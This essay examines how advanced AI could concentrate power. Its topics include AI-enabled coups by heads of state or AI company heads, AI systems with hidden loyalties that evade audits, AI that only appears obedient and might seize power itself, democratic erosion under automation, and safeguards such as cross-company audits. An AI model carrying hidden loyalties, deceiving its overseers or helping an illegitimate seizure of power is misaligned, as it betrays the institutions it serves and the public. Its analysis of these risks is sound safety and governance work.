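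Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal (2025) would open ownership of the leading AI companies to investors around the world. As Trammell and Patel describe it, the United States and other leading countries would merge their most advanced AI efforts into a few huge companies, or even one. These companies would trade publicly, and governments would regulate them like utilities. Small investors, including foreigners, could then buy into the firms most likely to grow, which now often stay private. Because it includes foreigners, the proposal is one of the few remedies that could help people in countries with little capital of their own.

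The proposal depends on investors in Lagos or Jakarta trusting that the American government, or whichever government hosted the company, would never seize their shares, block their dividends or let insiders dilute them. That would be hard to believe if the company became the most important military asset in the world. A merger would also leave fewer independent developers, so the proposal could spread ownership while concentrating control over the technology. And the right to buy shares would do little for people who can't afford any. Almost any American can open a brokerage account, but 42% owned no stock as of 2022. To reach them, and the far larger number of people elsewhere with no savings, someone would have to give the shares away.

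## Seizing a state with AI in place of people

Public funds and taxes on capital work only while the government that runs them answers to its citizens. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy.

"Coup" here covers three kinds of takeover. In a military coup, officers overthrow the government by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on his power one by one. In the third kind, which has almost no precedent, the head of an AI company takes over.

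The argument starts from the fact that a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems and robots did all this work, whoever controlled them wouldn't need anyone else's consent. This requires AI that beats top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, but it doesn't require anyone to have solved alignment. A plotter might rely on systems that only seem obedient, and the coup could succeed before those systems took power for themselves.

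### How often coups happen

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. About 54% of attempted coups succeeded, or 41% if conspiracies count as failures.

Powell and Thyne (2011) started a separate list of coup attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and still update the list. Using their data, *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, over more than 12,000 country-years. In an average year, a country therefore had about a 4% chance of an attempt and about a 2% chance of a successful one.

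That average overstates the risk in mature democracies, where even coup attempts are rare. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. At 2% a year, Canada would have a successful coup about every 50 years, but it has never had one.

The count also leaves out most of what Forethought worries about. Powell and Thyne include only attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. That excludes executive coups, in which a president abolishes the limits on his own power, and seizures of power by the head of a company, who isn't part of the state. Democracies have a worse record against executive coups than against the kind Powell and Thyne count. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian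 by 2020.

### What decides a coup

According to Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), soldiers mostly side with whoever they expect to win, a thesis Davidson explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Nobody in an army wants a bloodbath or wants to lose, so each officer tries to guess what the others will do. A government that most soldiers dislike can survive if each of them believes the rest will defend it.

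Plotters therefore try to change what everyone expects. They capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. Or they gather the senior generals, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because those who prefer it can't safely find out that they agree with each other.

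Only part of this would carry over to an automated army. When orders conflict, machines do what their makers trained them to do rather than guess which side will win, so the outcome may depend less on what happens during the coup than on decisions officials made when they bought the system. Capturing a radio station would also achieve little against machines that accept only authenticated orders.

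But Davidson points out that a coup might need only 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing whenever it was unclear who was in charge. Doing nothing would help whoever moved first, even though it sounds like the cautious setting.

AI could also make it easier to bluff the officers who remain. Forethought imagines an army in which nearly everyone consults the same AI adviser. Plotters who hacked it could make every copy simultaneously report that the coup already had broad support.

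Plotters also have to govern after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because of widespread discontent. A regime that could replace uncooperative workers with machines could ignore that kind of pressure, but replacing them takes far more automation than seizing a capital. For some years, AI could make it easier to take power while strikes could still end a regime.

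### Machines that obey the person in office

Forethought's first risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader and follows that person's orders even when they break the law. A head of state may be able to get such a workforce without secrecy.

Suppose a country is rushing to replace soldiers with robots because a rival is doing the same. The president says the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for making sure the instructions are legal. If the operators are removed and the AI still follows every instruction, the president has an army that won't refuse an illegal order. Davidson thinks the American Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control over the armed forces, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid such an army.

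Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since military systems would get a lot of scrutiny. The worry is that leaders would want obedient systems even if they had no plans for a coup, and that scrutiny tends to weaken in a crisis. The alternative to obedient systems is also hard to specify, because laws, orders and ethical norms often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal.

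The same change could happen more slowly in the civil service. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor rule against opponents and watch them much more closely. AI would also replace the employees who might have refused, stalled or told a journalist. Replacing them would do the most damage in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

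### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The head of an AI company has no legal authority over an army, so he would have to deceive the people who buy his systems. The second risk factor is AI that appears to serve the institution using it but secretly serves someone else. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, few people may be watching, and a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached military systems. By then, checks at the point of purchase might be too late, and an auditor with weaker AI than the developer might not find the hidden loyalty.

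Hidden loyalties are still easy to detect, and Davidson thinks this route has a much higher technical hurdle than the president's. Somebody might invent a better test years later and expose the plot. A modern army would also combine hundreds of different AI systems in complicated ways, with contractors reviewing the designs, and it may be impossible to make all of those systems loyal to one person. A company head might not know whether the plan could work until very late.

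Davidson doesn't know of any weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own products. He says this is because weapons have needed soldiers to use them, and because armies buy from several companies, which would all have to collude. Robots could remove the need for soldiers, but companies would still have to collude as long as several of them could build the best AI.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If everyone had AI that excelled at strategy and hacking, a plotter's opponents could use it too. Forethought expects fewer developers at the frontier, because costs are rising and governments may merge projects. It also expects fewer people inside each project to have full access. Companies will restrict dangerous abilities, but a chief executive or a president may be able to demand an exemption.

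Leading companies have since begun to restrict access to their AI models' strongest hacking abilities, which supports part of this, but the lead still changes hands often. Whether one company could have abilities its rivals lack therefore depends on whether it could pull far ahead, which is still unsettled. Within a company, access could narrow to fewer people even if the race stayed close.

Davidson is unsure whether exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough for an executive coup. Its most obvious use would be for advice on putting loyal systems into the army and the government. But AI systems openly loyal to the head of state could be enough by themselves. That makes the head of state's route look more likely than the company's, at least while several companies have similarly capable AI. It needs fewer technical breakthroughs, and each step can have a legal justification.

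### From one state to the rest of the world

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Nobody can direct all of that today, but a coup leader with an automated state perhaps could. Even then, the coup wouldn't by itself give one person control of most of the world.

A dictator could then remove one of the main obstacles to his country outgrowing others. Davidson thinks the United States is unlikely to take everything for itself while power within it is divided, because some Americans care about trade and allies, and rival companies undercut each other when they sell AI abroad. A dictator could make all the companies charge monopoly prices abroad, or stop them from selling there at all.

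Outgrowing the rest of the world would probably still take years, and foreign suppliers and nuclear powers could resist during that time. An open seizure of power would probably alarm them sooner than fast growth alone would.

Power could also become concentrated through takeovers in many countries, without anyone ruling the world. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed at least half the steps. He doubts that refusing to sell them AI would do more than delay this, since China will eventually build its own and sell it to other autocracies.

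Most of the world's people already live under autocracy, and for them the main danger is that AI could make their rulers impossible to remove. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024. Since coups are most common outside robust democracies, many of those leaders were probably autocrats. AI guards that never change sides would protect a ruler from his generals as well as from crowds. A world with several dozen such rulers would be less extreme than a world with one, but a few people would still make nearly all the important decisions.

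The historical success rates are of little use for predicting how long such rule would last, because Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for seven days. Forethought thinks AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely. Davidson suggests that a dictator could avoid falling behind freer economies by keeping markets and putting loyal AI at the important decision points, though he says he hasn't thought this through.

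A ruler without rivals at home could still lose a war. He could also discover that his machines had never really obeyed him, in which case power would pass to them rather than return to the public.

### Who would resist, and how

Most people in power would lose from someone else's coup, so safeguards against coups should have broad support while nobody knows who would be able to attempt one. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but it thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. Some safeguards, such as contract terms between a government and its AI supplier, also can't be removed without another party's consent.

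Training AI systems to obey the law would be a strong defence against a military coup, which is plainly illegal, but a weaker one against an executive coup, because a leader who has filled the courts and legislature with loyalists can change the law first. If the systems were trained to defer to the judges, the judges could stage a coup, whereas today an army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed all the powers of government. Davidson suggests that AI should predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. This standard is vague, but he thinks AI can work with vague standards much as people do.

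Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised the opposite problem, that a perfectly law-abiding army of machines might prevent good rebellions along with bad ones. He pointed out that the United States exists because colonists broke British law. Davidson conceded that a naive version of the rule could lock in too much. He added that the design of any automated army will determine whom it supports in a crisis, even if nobody chose this deliberately.

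Hidden loyalties are easier to catch when there is more than one developer. Davidson proposes that companies audit each other's systems, and that one company's AI could operate a military robot while another's could shut it down. If each system had a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to somebody, and the chances were independent, the chance that both were would be 0.25%. For the safeguard to fail, they would also have to be loyal to the same person. The protection mostly disappears if one company's AI helped build both systems.

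Forethought also wants developers to share access to powerful AI systems. It suggests that most strategic and political capabilities could be public, and that where this is too risky, legislators from every party, auditors and the developer's own employees should have access. It recommends that several government bodies oversee weapons design capabilities, because sharing those widely would also arm terrorists.

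Plotters would also have to trust their own AI. Filan argued that a company that builds AI with hidden loyalties has shown that AI can hide its goals, so the company should worry about what the AI is hiding from it. Davidson wasn't convinced, because a system trained to pass outsiders' tests may still be caught by tests it has never seen, and the company could keep those for itself. But he agreed that a plotter would have to push AI into the army faster than rivals did, and that anyone seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate.

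How much this fear matters depends on what the plotter has to lose. A company head who values his present life almost as much as ruling the country needs a very high chance of success to meet Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition for a worthwhile attack. If he needs a 90% chance and there is a 5% chance that the AI will betray him, the rest of the plan must have about a 95% chance of working. Someone who cares much more about power, or expects to lose his position anyway, would accept a lower chance of success. The fear would also fade if people came to believe that alignment was solved.

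### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Forethought recommends that developers write rules against coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's current framework, *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, contains a rule close to this. As quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, a human check that automation could remove.

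Such a request is hard to recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to or why. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and refuse a sufficiently dangerous request even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. This works better when someone asks for a weapon recipe than when they want help with a takeover, because much of the work in an executive coup would look like ordinary lobbying, legal research or administration. Forethought warns that the pattern might show up only across many sessions, so it recommends that companies log and review how people use their models, as well as training the models to refuse.

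OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gives them, and red-line principles based on human safety and human rights. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be ruling on morality at a very broad level. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose. This promise directly addresses Hadshar's worry about biased advisers, but it covers only products that OpenAI runs itself.

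Anthropic asks for more moral judgement from the model, and OpenAI seems warier of that. Both approaches are risky, because a model that judges legitimacy for itself may judge wrongly, and one that relies on a chain of command is safe only if the people at the top are trustworthy.

Both companies also write their own rules. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, objects that a real constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft. He is probably right, but while the document is easy to amend, Anthropic can remove the rule against helping the company seize power. A published rule also gives little protection against an executive who has an internal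 model with few guardrails, and Forethought notes that employees of AI companies can use such models.

### Restraining companies without empowering a president

Outside enforcement would help, and the government is the obvious enforcer. But giving a government the power to inspect every leading AI project and overrule the people who run it would make an executive coup easier, and that is already the route to seizing power that needs the fewest technical breakthroughs.

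The objection is strongest against merging all frontier development into one state project. Nobody outside such a project would have AI good enough to check it for hidden loyalties. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best systems, and the army would depend on a single supplier. Forethought accepts that a merger could reduce racing and make models harder to steal, but advises against it unless other risks make it necessary.

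Davidson doesn't think leaving companies alone is safe either. Very little constrains them now, and they would be in a weak position to refuse a president who demanded models without guardrails. He thinks a carefully designed central project could even improve on the present situation, though he would prefer several competing projects under regulation.

A legislature or court can have the power to inspect a model's capabilities, or block its use in the army, without the power to give it orders. This kind of oversight adds people who can say no, whereas giving the executive its own unrestricted copy of the model removes them. Keeping these powers separate may be hard in practice, because national security is mostly the executive's business. Legislators tend to defer to the president in a war scare, which is also when an army is most likely to buy robots in a hurry.

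## Democracy when the state no longer needs workers

A country could also stop being democratic in substance without anyone attempting a coup. Governments today need most of their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and in a major war as soldiers, which gives people some leverage even between elections. Von Knebel argues in *Tearing at the Seams* (2026) that modern democracies arose under unusual conditions that may not last. Automation threatens them more if governments listen to people because they are useful rather than because they vote.

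### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a way for elites to make a promise that people will believe. At first a rich elite sets taxes, and everyone else can either accept them or revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the elite would rather share some of its income than lose all of it. But everyone knows that the elite could stop sharing once the danger passes.

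Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which the elite receives 60 and everyone else 40. A revolt would certainly succeed but would permanently destroy 40% of the economy, leaving the rebels with 60 a year, 20 more than they get now. When success is certain, people gain from revolting whenever the elite's share of income is larger than the share that fighting destroys. The elite could match the rebels' gain by handing over 20 every year. But if people can organise a revolt only one year in five, the elite has no reason to pay in the other four. Even if it gave up its whole 60 in each year when a revolt was possible, that would average only 12 a year, so people who look ahead would refuse the offer and revolt.

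Extending the vote solves the problem because voters then decide how much to redistribute every year, including years when the elite is not under threat. The elite can't easily reverse this because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, taking the vote back requires either broad consent or a coup.

The elite can also respond with force. If repression costs it 30 a year and democracy costs it 20, it will prefer democracy, but it will switch to repression if automated police reduce that cost to 5.

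Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that automation could undo what industrialisation did for democracy. Trammell and Patel discuss his argument and partly reject it. Industrialisation made democracy less threatening to elites, because a factory is harder to divide than a landed estate and its owner benefits when taxes pay for schools. It also made refusing democracy riskier, because workers gathered in cities, could stop production and made up the mass armies. With full automation, strikes and refusals of military service would achieve nothing, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare payments might well vote for radical redistribution.

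Garfinkel adds that dictatorship was normal for most of the 5,000 years in which states have existed, while democracy has been common for about 200. This argument seems weaker than the economic one. Nearly everyone farmed for most of that time, so the record provides little evidence about societies as rich and literate as today's, let alone automated ones.

In the numerical example, full automation would leave ordinary people with no income from work and the elite with all 100. Ordinary people would have a strong reason to revolt but perhaps little chance of winning. If a failed revolt leaves them with nothing, the elite can buy them off with a yearly payment of 60 times their chance of success, which is 30 if the chance is 50% and 0.6 if it is 1%. In an economy 100 times larger, even the smaller payment would be worth 60 in today's terms. That is more than people earned from work before,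 so they could be comfortable while having almost no influence over anything else.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model mainly explains how people without the vote get it. In an established democracy, voters already decide who sets taxes and commands the army. Losing the ability to revolt wouldn't take that power from them, but it would make it safer for someone else to try to take it. People in today's autocracies would be worse off, because they would lose one of the main ways people have won the vote.

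### What leaders buy with public money

Elections also affect how leaders spend. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003, assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. A king might need just over half the nobility, while an elected president needs roughly half the voters. An autocrat may hold elections in which millions vote, but depend on a few thousand officers and officials.

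Suppose a leader has $100 billion to spend on staying in power. Split among 10,000 supporters, that is $10 million each, but among 50 million it is only $2,000 each. If the same money could pay for hospitals and clean air worth $5,000 to every resident, the smaller group would still prefer cash, while the larger would prefer the public goods. With these figures, public goods are the better buy for any leader who needs more than 20 million supporters. A small coalition is also easier to keep loyal when the selectorate, the pool from which leaders draw their supporters, is large, because a member who helps a challenger take office has little chance of a place in the new coalition.

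None of this requires voters to have jobs. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why the incentive to provide public goods would weaken, and within the theory they are right. However, the theory takes the size of the winning coalition as given. It predicts what leaders do while votes decide who governs, but is much less useful for predicting whether votes will continue to decide that. An autocrat's few thousand supporters matter because they command soldiers and run ministries. If machines did that work, the coalition could shrink to almost nobody.

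### What oil money has done to politics

States that live on oil are the nearest real test, because they can collect a great deal of money without needing many people to work. Political scientists call them rentier states, since much of their income is rent from a resource instead of taxes on what citizens produce. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a book-length series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, puts oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. It puts the share from all corporate taxes at 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022.

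Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per person. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the Norwegian state took a large part in producing the oil and designed its taxes to guarantee itself a large income. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and the state still gets most of its revenue from other sources. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, but much weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs its people's taxes.

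Resource-rich autocracies differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most people remained in abject poverty.

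Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers believed they faced. Oman's sultan began building schools and clinics while he was fighting a Marxist rebellion in the province of Dhofar. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that fear of revolt leads rulers to redistribute. But the sultan did not give Omanis a vote, so fear of revolt does not always lead to democracy.

Two comparisons are too few to show what oil usually does. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* calls a landmark study, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences such as income. Countries that exported more oil were more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't. Ross tested three explanations: rulers use oil money to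 keep taxes low and reward supporters, they spend it on security forces, and growth from oil doesn't bring the changes in education and work that tend to produce democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries that rely on oil may have had weak institutions beforehand, which could explain why they are less democratic than other countries. Rather than compare countries with one another, Haber and Menaldo followed each one over a long period, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and tested whether it became less democratic as it came to depend more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and many of their tests pointed slightly towards more democracy.

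In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the long record combines two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and received the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make a move to democracy less likely after that change. If they are right, whether rulers control the income from a valuable resource matters more than whether their country has one.

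Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. In an economic model described by Princeton University, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are likewise much more likely to end up with strong institutions, though a fall in commodity prices can push even a diversified region into a dependence that is hard to escape.

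Oil seems to have helped autocrats stay in power more than it has brought down established democracies. But Venezuela, Davidson's main example of an executive coup, was a major oil producer, which is a reason not to rely on this pattern.

### Where AI differs from oil

Some of the differences between oil income and AI income favour democracy. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so their rulers can prosper even if the domestic economy collapses, whereas AI companies may earn much of their income from customers at home. Oil often made governments rich before they had reliable courts or tax offices, but several of the countries that would earn the most from AI have long had both. Private companies currently own the leading AI systems, so governments have to tax the income rather than receive it directly.

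Other differences make AI a greater threat to democracy than oil. An oil state still needs guards and civil servants, who have families and can change sides. Even with Norway's oil wealth, no one could run the country without Norwegians. Machines could replace guards and civil servants along with other workers. Oil can also run out or fall in price, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to educate people for other work. AI may keep improving, which could remove that reason.

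An established democracy may be able to survive when the state no longer needs its citizens' taxes, since Norway has remained a democracy while needing them less. But no country has yet stopped needing its citizens' taxes, labour and military service at the same time.

### Two accounts of how people lose influence

Drago and Laine think this combination would be worse than the resource curse. States and companies, they say, look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can affect who holds power. Education, reliable courts and small business support pay for themselves when they make citizens more productive. If AI does the work, these investments no longer pay. Even if parents still preferred human teachers, the state would have lost its financial reason to fund schools. A state that taxed AI heavily to give everyone an income might also fall behind rivals that didn't.

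*The Intelligence Curse* doesn't treat this outcome as inevitable. It grants that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but argues that material incentives shape societies in the long run. In the Bronze Age, for example, bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could have the best weapons, and power became centralised. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became more widely spread. On this view, countries can choose only among forms of government that let them compete with their rivals. Liberal democracy has done well because educated, free people made countries richer and stronger, but under full automation a country's wealth and strength would no longer depend on them.

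The bronze example supports the general claim less than it seems to, because chariot armies faced neighbours who could conquer them within a season. A rich democracy with nuclear weapons and reliable allies can survive being somewhat less efficient than its rivals, at least unless growth becomes so fast that a small difference in policy soon makes a large difference in power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a broader process they call gradual disempowerment. People influence the economy, culture and the state through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also less visibly, because none of these systems can run without them. An official who refuses an order or a worker who leaves a bad employer helps keep institutions tolerable without planning to. As AI takes over more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence could weaken. The changes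 may also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can shape public opinion and policy, which helps them grow richer still.

Drago and Laine's argument depends on a powerful group that stops caring about everyone else, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without one. Even executives and ministers could lose influence if each had to hand more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. Elections might continue throughout, as in Hadshar's sketch of the United States, but without oligarchs holding the real power.

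If people lose their influence gradually, they have time to object. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that accounts of this gradual loss assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a strong assumption, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes, and a government could win an election by promising to slow AI down. It might not keep the promise if rival countries carried on. Governments have understood the main dangers of climate change for decades, but many still avoid costly action for fear that others won't follow.

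Drago and Laine propose building technology that keeps people economically useful and able to challenge those in power. Acemoglu's recent proposals are broadly similar. According to MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive*, he favours a "working-class liberalism" that puts shared prosperity, jobs and public services first. Trammell and Patel think that steering technology to preserve labour's importance permanently would be hopeless. They are probably right if machines become better and cheaper than people at everything, but keeping people useful for an extra decade or two could give voters time to write rules while they have more leverage.

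### Why Goldstein and Salib expect democracy to survive

Goldstein and Salib begin their reply with Karl Marx, who saw falling wages, accumulating capital and increasingly concentrated power in the early industrial economy and predicted that these trends would lead to a crisis capitalism couldn't survive. They say those pressures were real, but wages are now far higher than in Marx's day, inequality is lower and more people share political power. In their view, Marx didn't account for markets creating kinds of work that nobody could have imagined, or for democratic governments building welfare states. People who forecast disaster from AI may be making the same mistake by projecting one harmful trend forward while assuming institutions won't change.

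This is a good warning against assuming that any incentive determines the outcome. However, much of what proved Marx wrong depended on labour being scarce. Capital accumulation raised wages because employers needed workers to run the machines, and those workers could strike. Goldstein and Salib describe the early industrial countries as liberal, but Britain didn't give all men the vote until 1918, after a century of industrial growth and a war that had required millions of soldiers. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about why elites shared power, full automation would remove one of the forces that proved Marx wrong.

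Goldstein and Salib then go through five standard arguments for democracy and ask whether each survives:

- *Voters pool information.* A large electorate can judge better than any one person if each voter is right more often than not. This matters less once AI makes individual predictions very accurate.
- *Leaders provide public goods.* Selectorate theory still applies.
- *The vote makes redistribution credible.* This survives if elites still have reason to fear revolt, which Goldstein and Salib consider hard to predict.
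- *Elections correct mistakes.* Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, only to notice that things are going badly and remove the government. This matters more when the future is uncertain and a dictator might live for centuries.
- *Democracy helps people with different values compromise.* This also becomes more valuable if the future contains a wider variety of minds and more destructive weapons.

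Most of these are reasons to want democracy rather than reasons to expect it. The public benefits greatly when mistakes are corrected, but a ruler who makes them may not want them corrected. Public goods and credible redistribution are the exceptions, because they give leaders and elites selfish reasons to behave well. They therefore matter most in judging which future is more likely.

The reply to the gradual disempowerment argument is that a democratic government would face overwhelming pressure to redistribute, because voters don't want to starve and nearly all of them would need help at once. If redistribution gave them a large share of income, they would remain the main customers, and the economy would keep producing what they wanted. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become politically easier, because governments would no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work,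 and people tend to regard inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

Goldstein and Salib also deny that a state funded by taxes on AI would resemble an oil state. Hazem Beblawi, whose 1987 analysis of rentier states is the usual source for the comparison, counted a state as rentier only if its rent came from abroad and only a few people were needed to collect it. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on those citizens to pay tax and keep production going, much as it depends on workers now, and they could withhold cooperation as workers can strike.

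This is right about who has leverage, but those people are owners, and the richest tenth of American households hold nearly all the public stock that households own. A strike by owners would therefore look more like a few boards of directors negotiating with the treasury than like a general strike. Goldstein and Salib answer that heavy redistribution would spread ownership, which would make the state depend on a broad public again. That could happen, but the redistribution would have to start while ownership is still narrow.

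Goldstein and Salib have a second answer for that case. Suppose one private company owned all the AI labour in a democracy. Its owners would be a tiny minority of voters, so politicians could win elections by taxing, regulating or even seizing the company. Goldstein and Salib call this a stable equilibrium. It is probably their best argument, because it makes extreme concentration of wealth a reason for political action against it. It works only if voters understand their interests despite whatever AI advisers tell them, the company cannot move its machines abroad, and the police obey the government in a dispute with the firm that supplies their equipment. It also works only for people who can vote in the country where the owners are.

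Goldstein and Salib also question whether human work would become worthless. If computing power is scarce and an hour of an AI system's time is worth $1,000 when spent on research, a company may prefer to pay a person $100 for bookkeeping that the AI could do faster. People's wages could then rise as AI became more valuable. But people could still be worse off, because they and AI systems both need land and energy, and wages would fall if there were enough AI to do all the valuable work. Scarce computing power might therefore keep many people employed during a long transition, but this is less reassuring once a company can build another machine for less than a year's wages.

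Goldstein and Salib also question the best-known argument for lock-in, the idea that AI could preserve one set of values indefinitely. The argument assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, and no such institution has ever existed. Regular elections, separated powers and individual rights are designed to prevent one, and Goldstein and Salib don't see why a wide range of groups in a liberal country would agree to create it. But the routes to concentrated power described earlier don't require those groups to agree, since a coup can succeed as long as its opponents fail to stop it.

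Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy would need new rules if AI systems became political participants. Under a rule of one AI, one vote, anyone who could afford more computing power could in effect buy an election by creating more voters who shared their opinions. They suggest denying votes to AI systems that act for particular people, and capping the total share of votes held by all other AI systems. They would put these limits in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

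### Whether people could still threaten a government

Much of the disagreement is about whether the public could still threaten to revolt. If elites had nothing to fear from the public, they would lose one selfish reason to accept elections and taxes. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that states may become much better at detecting a rebellion, but they give two reasons why the threat might remain.

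If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, leaders would have more to fear from the public, because ordinary people could get very destructive weapons. Trammell and Patel make a related point against Garfinkel. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy as well as from being necessary for production, and that many people might be able to destroy even after production no longer needs them. They compare the situation to physical fitness, which used to come from work. When work became sedentary, people started going to the gym, and a society could similarly find deliberate ways to keep power widely spread.

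The ability to cause a disaster is a poor substitute for the ability to revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people rebel together, and they stop when the elite gives them something they all want. Someone who threatens to release a virus endangers the rest of the public as much as the elite. Paying him would encourage others to make the same threat, and extending the vote wouldn't satisfy him if he wants money for himself. The government would more likely respond with much more surveillance, which would also make peaceful opposition harder. Trammell and Patel hope for a kind of power strong enough to demand a say but too weak to devastate the world, though they don't explain what it would be.

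A safer form would be a legal power to interrupt the machines. Automated police might, for instance, need authorisation every month from elected local councils, and stop working without it. If a government cancelled elections, hundreds of councils could then paralyse it without having any weapons. Engineers would have to build this restriction into the machines before any crisis, in a way that a president couldn't remove.

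Goldstein and Salib's other reason is that AI systems may have goals of their own. A ruler who replaced human soldiers and workers with such systems would have to bargain with them, and AI systems that owned little might also want redistribution. This could well keep one person from having absolute power. It is much less clear that ordinary people would benefit, because the ruler could satisfy the AI systems with resources that would otherwise go to the public. If the systems reliably obeyed the ruler, the ruler would not need to bargain with them.

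So the threat of revolt would probably decline, and Goldstein and Salib's case is strongest where it doesn't rely on that threat. Countries that enter full automation with real elections, several centres of power and voters who already receive a good share of capital income have a fair chance of staying democratic. Their citizens would be protecting an existing arrangement, and most elites would have reason to fear whoever tried to overturn it. The same argument gives very little hope to people who already live under autocracy, because their rulers don't need votes now and, with automation, could stop needing workers and soldiers as well.

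### What governments have done so far

By late 2026, governments had begun to regulate the most advanced AI models, but mainly to prevent accidents and misuse. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent regulator with access to a company's models makes it somewhat harder for the company to hide what those models can do. The Act also bans some tools of social control, such as scoring citizens on their general behaviour.

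These powers don't cover the cases that matter most for democracy. The Act exempts military and national security uses, so it doesn't set rules for whom an automated army should obey. Fines also don't stop a company from growing, and the largest companies can most easily afford to comply.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These might help restrain a chief executive who wanted exclusive use of a powerful model, if the auditor and the board were independent of him. But President Trump said he would choose the person who oversees the commitments, so this oversight would not limit a president.

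American states can pass their own laws, but a state law such as Illinois's SB 315 has no authority over how the federal government uses AI. Neither the AI Act nor the accord guarantees citizens any share of the income from automation, so elected governments still decide that through ordinary tax law.

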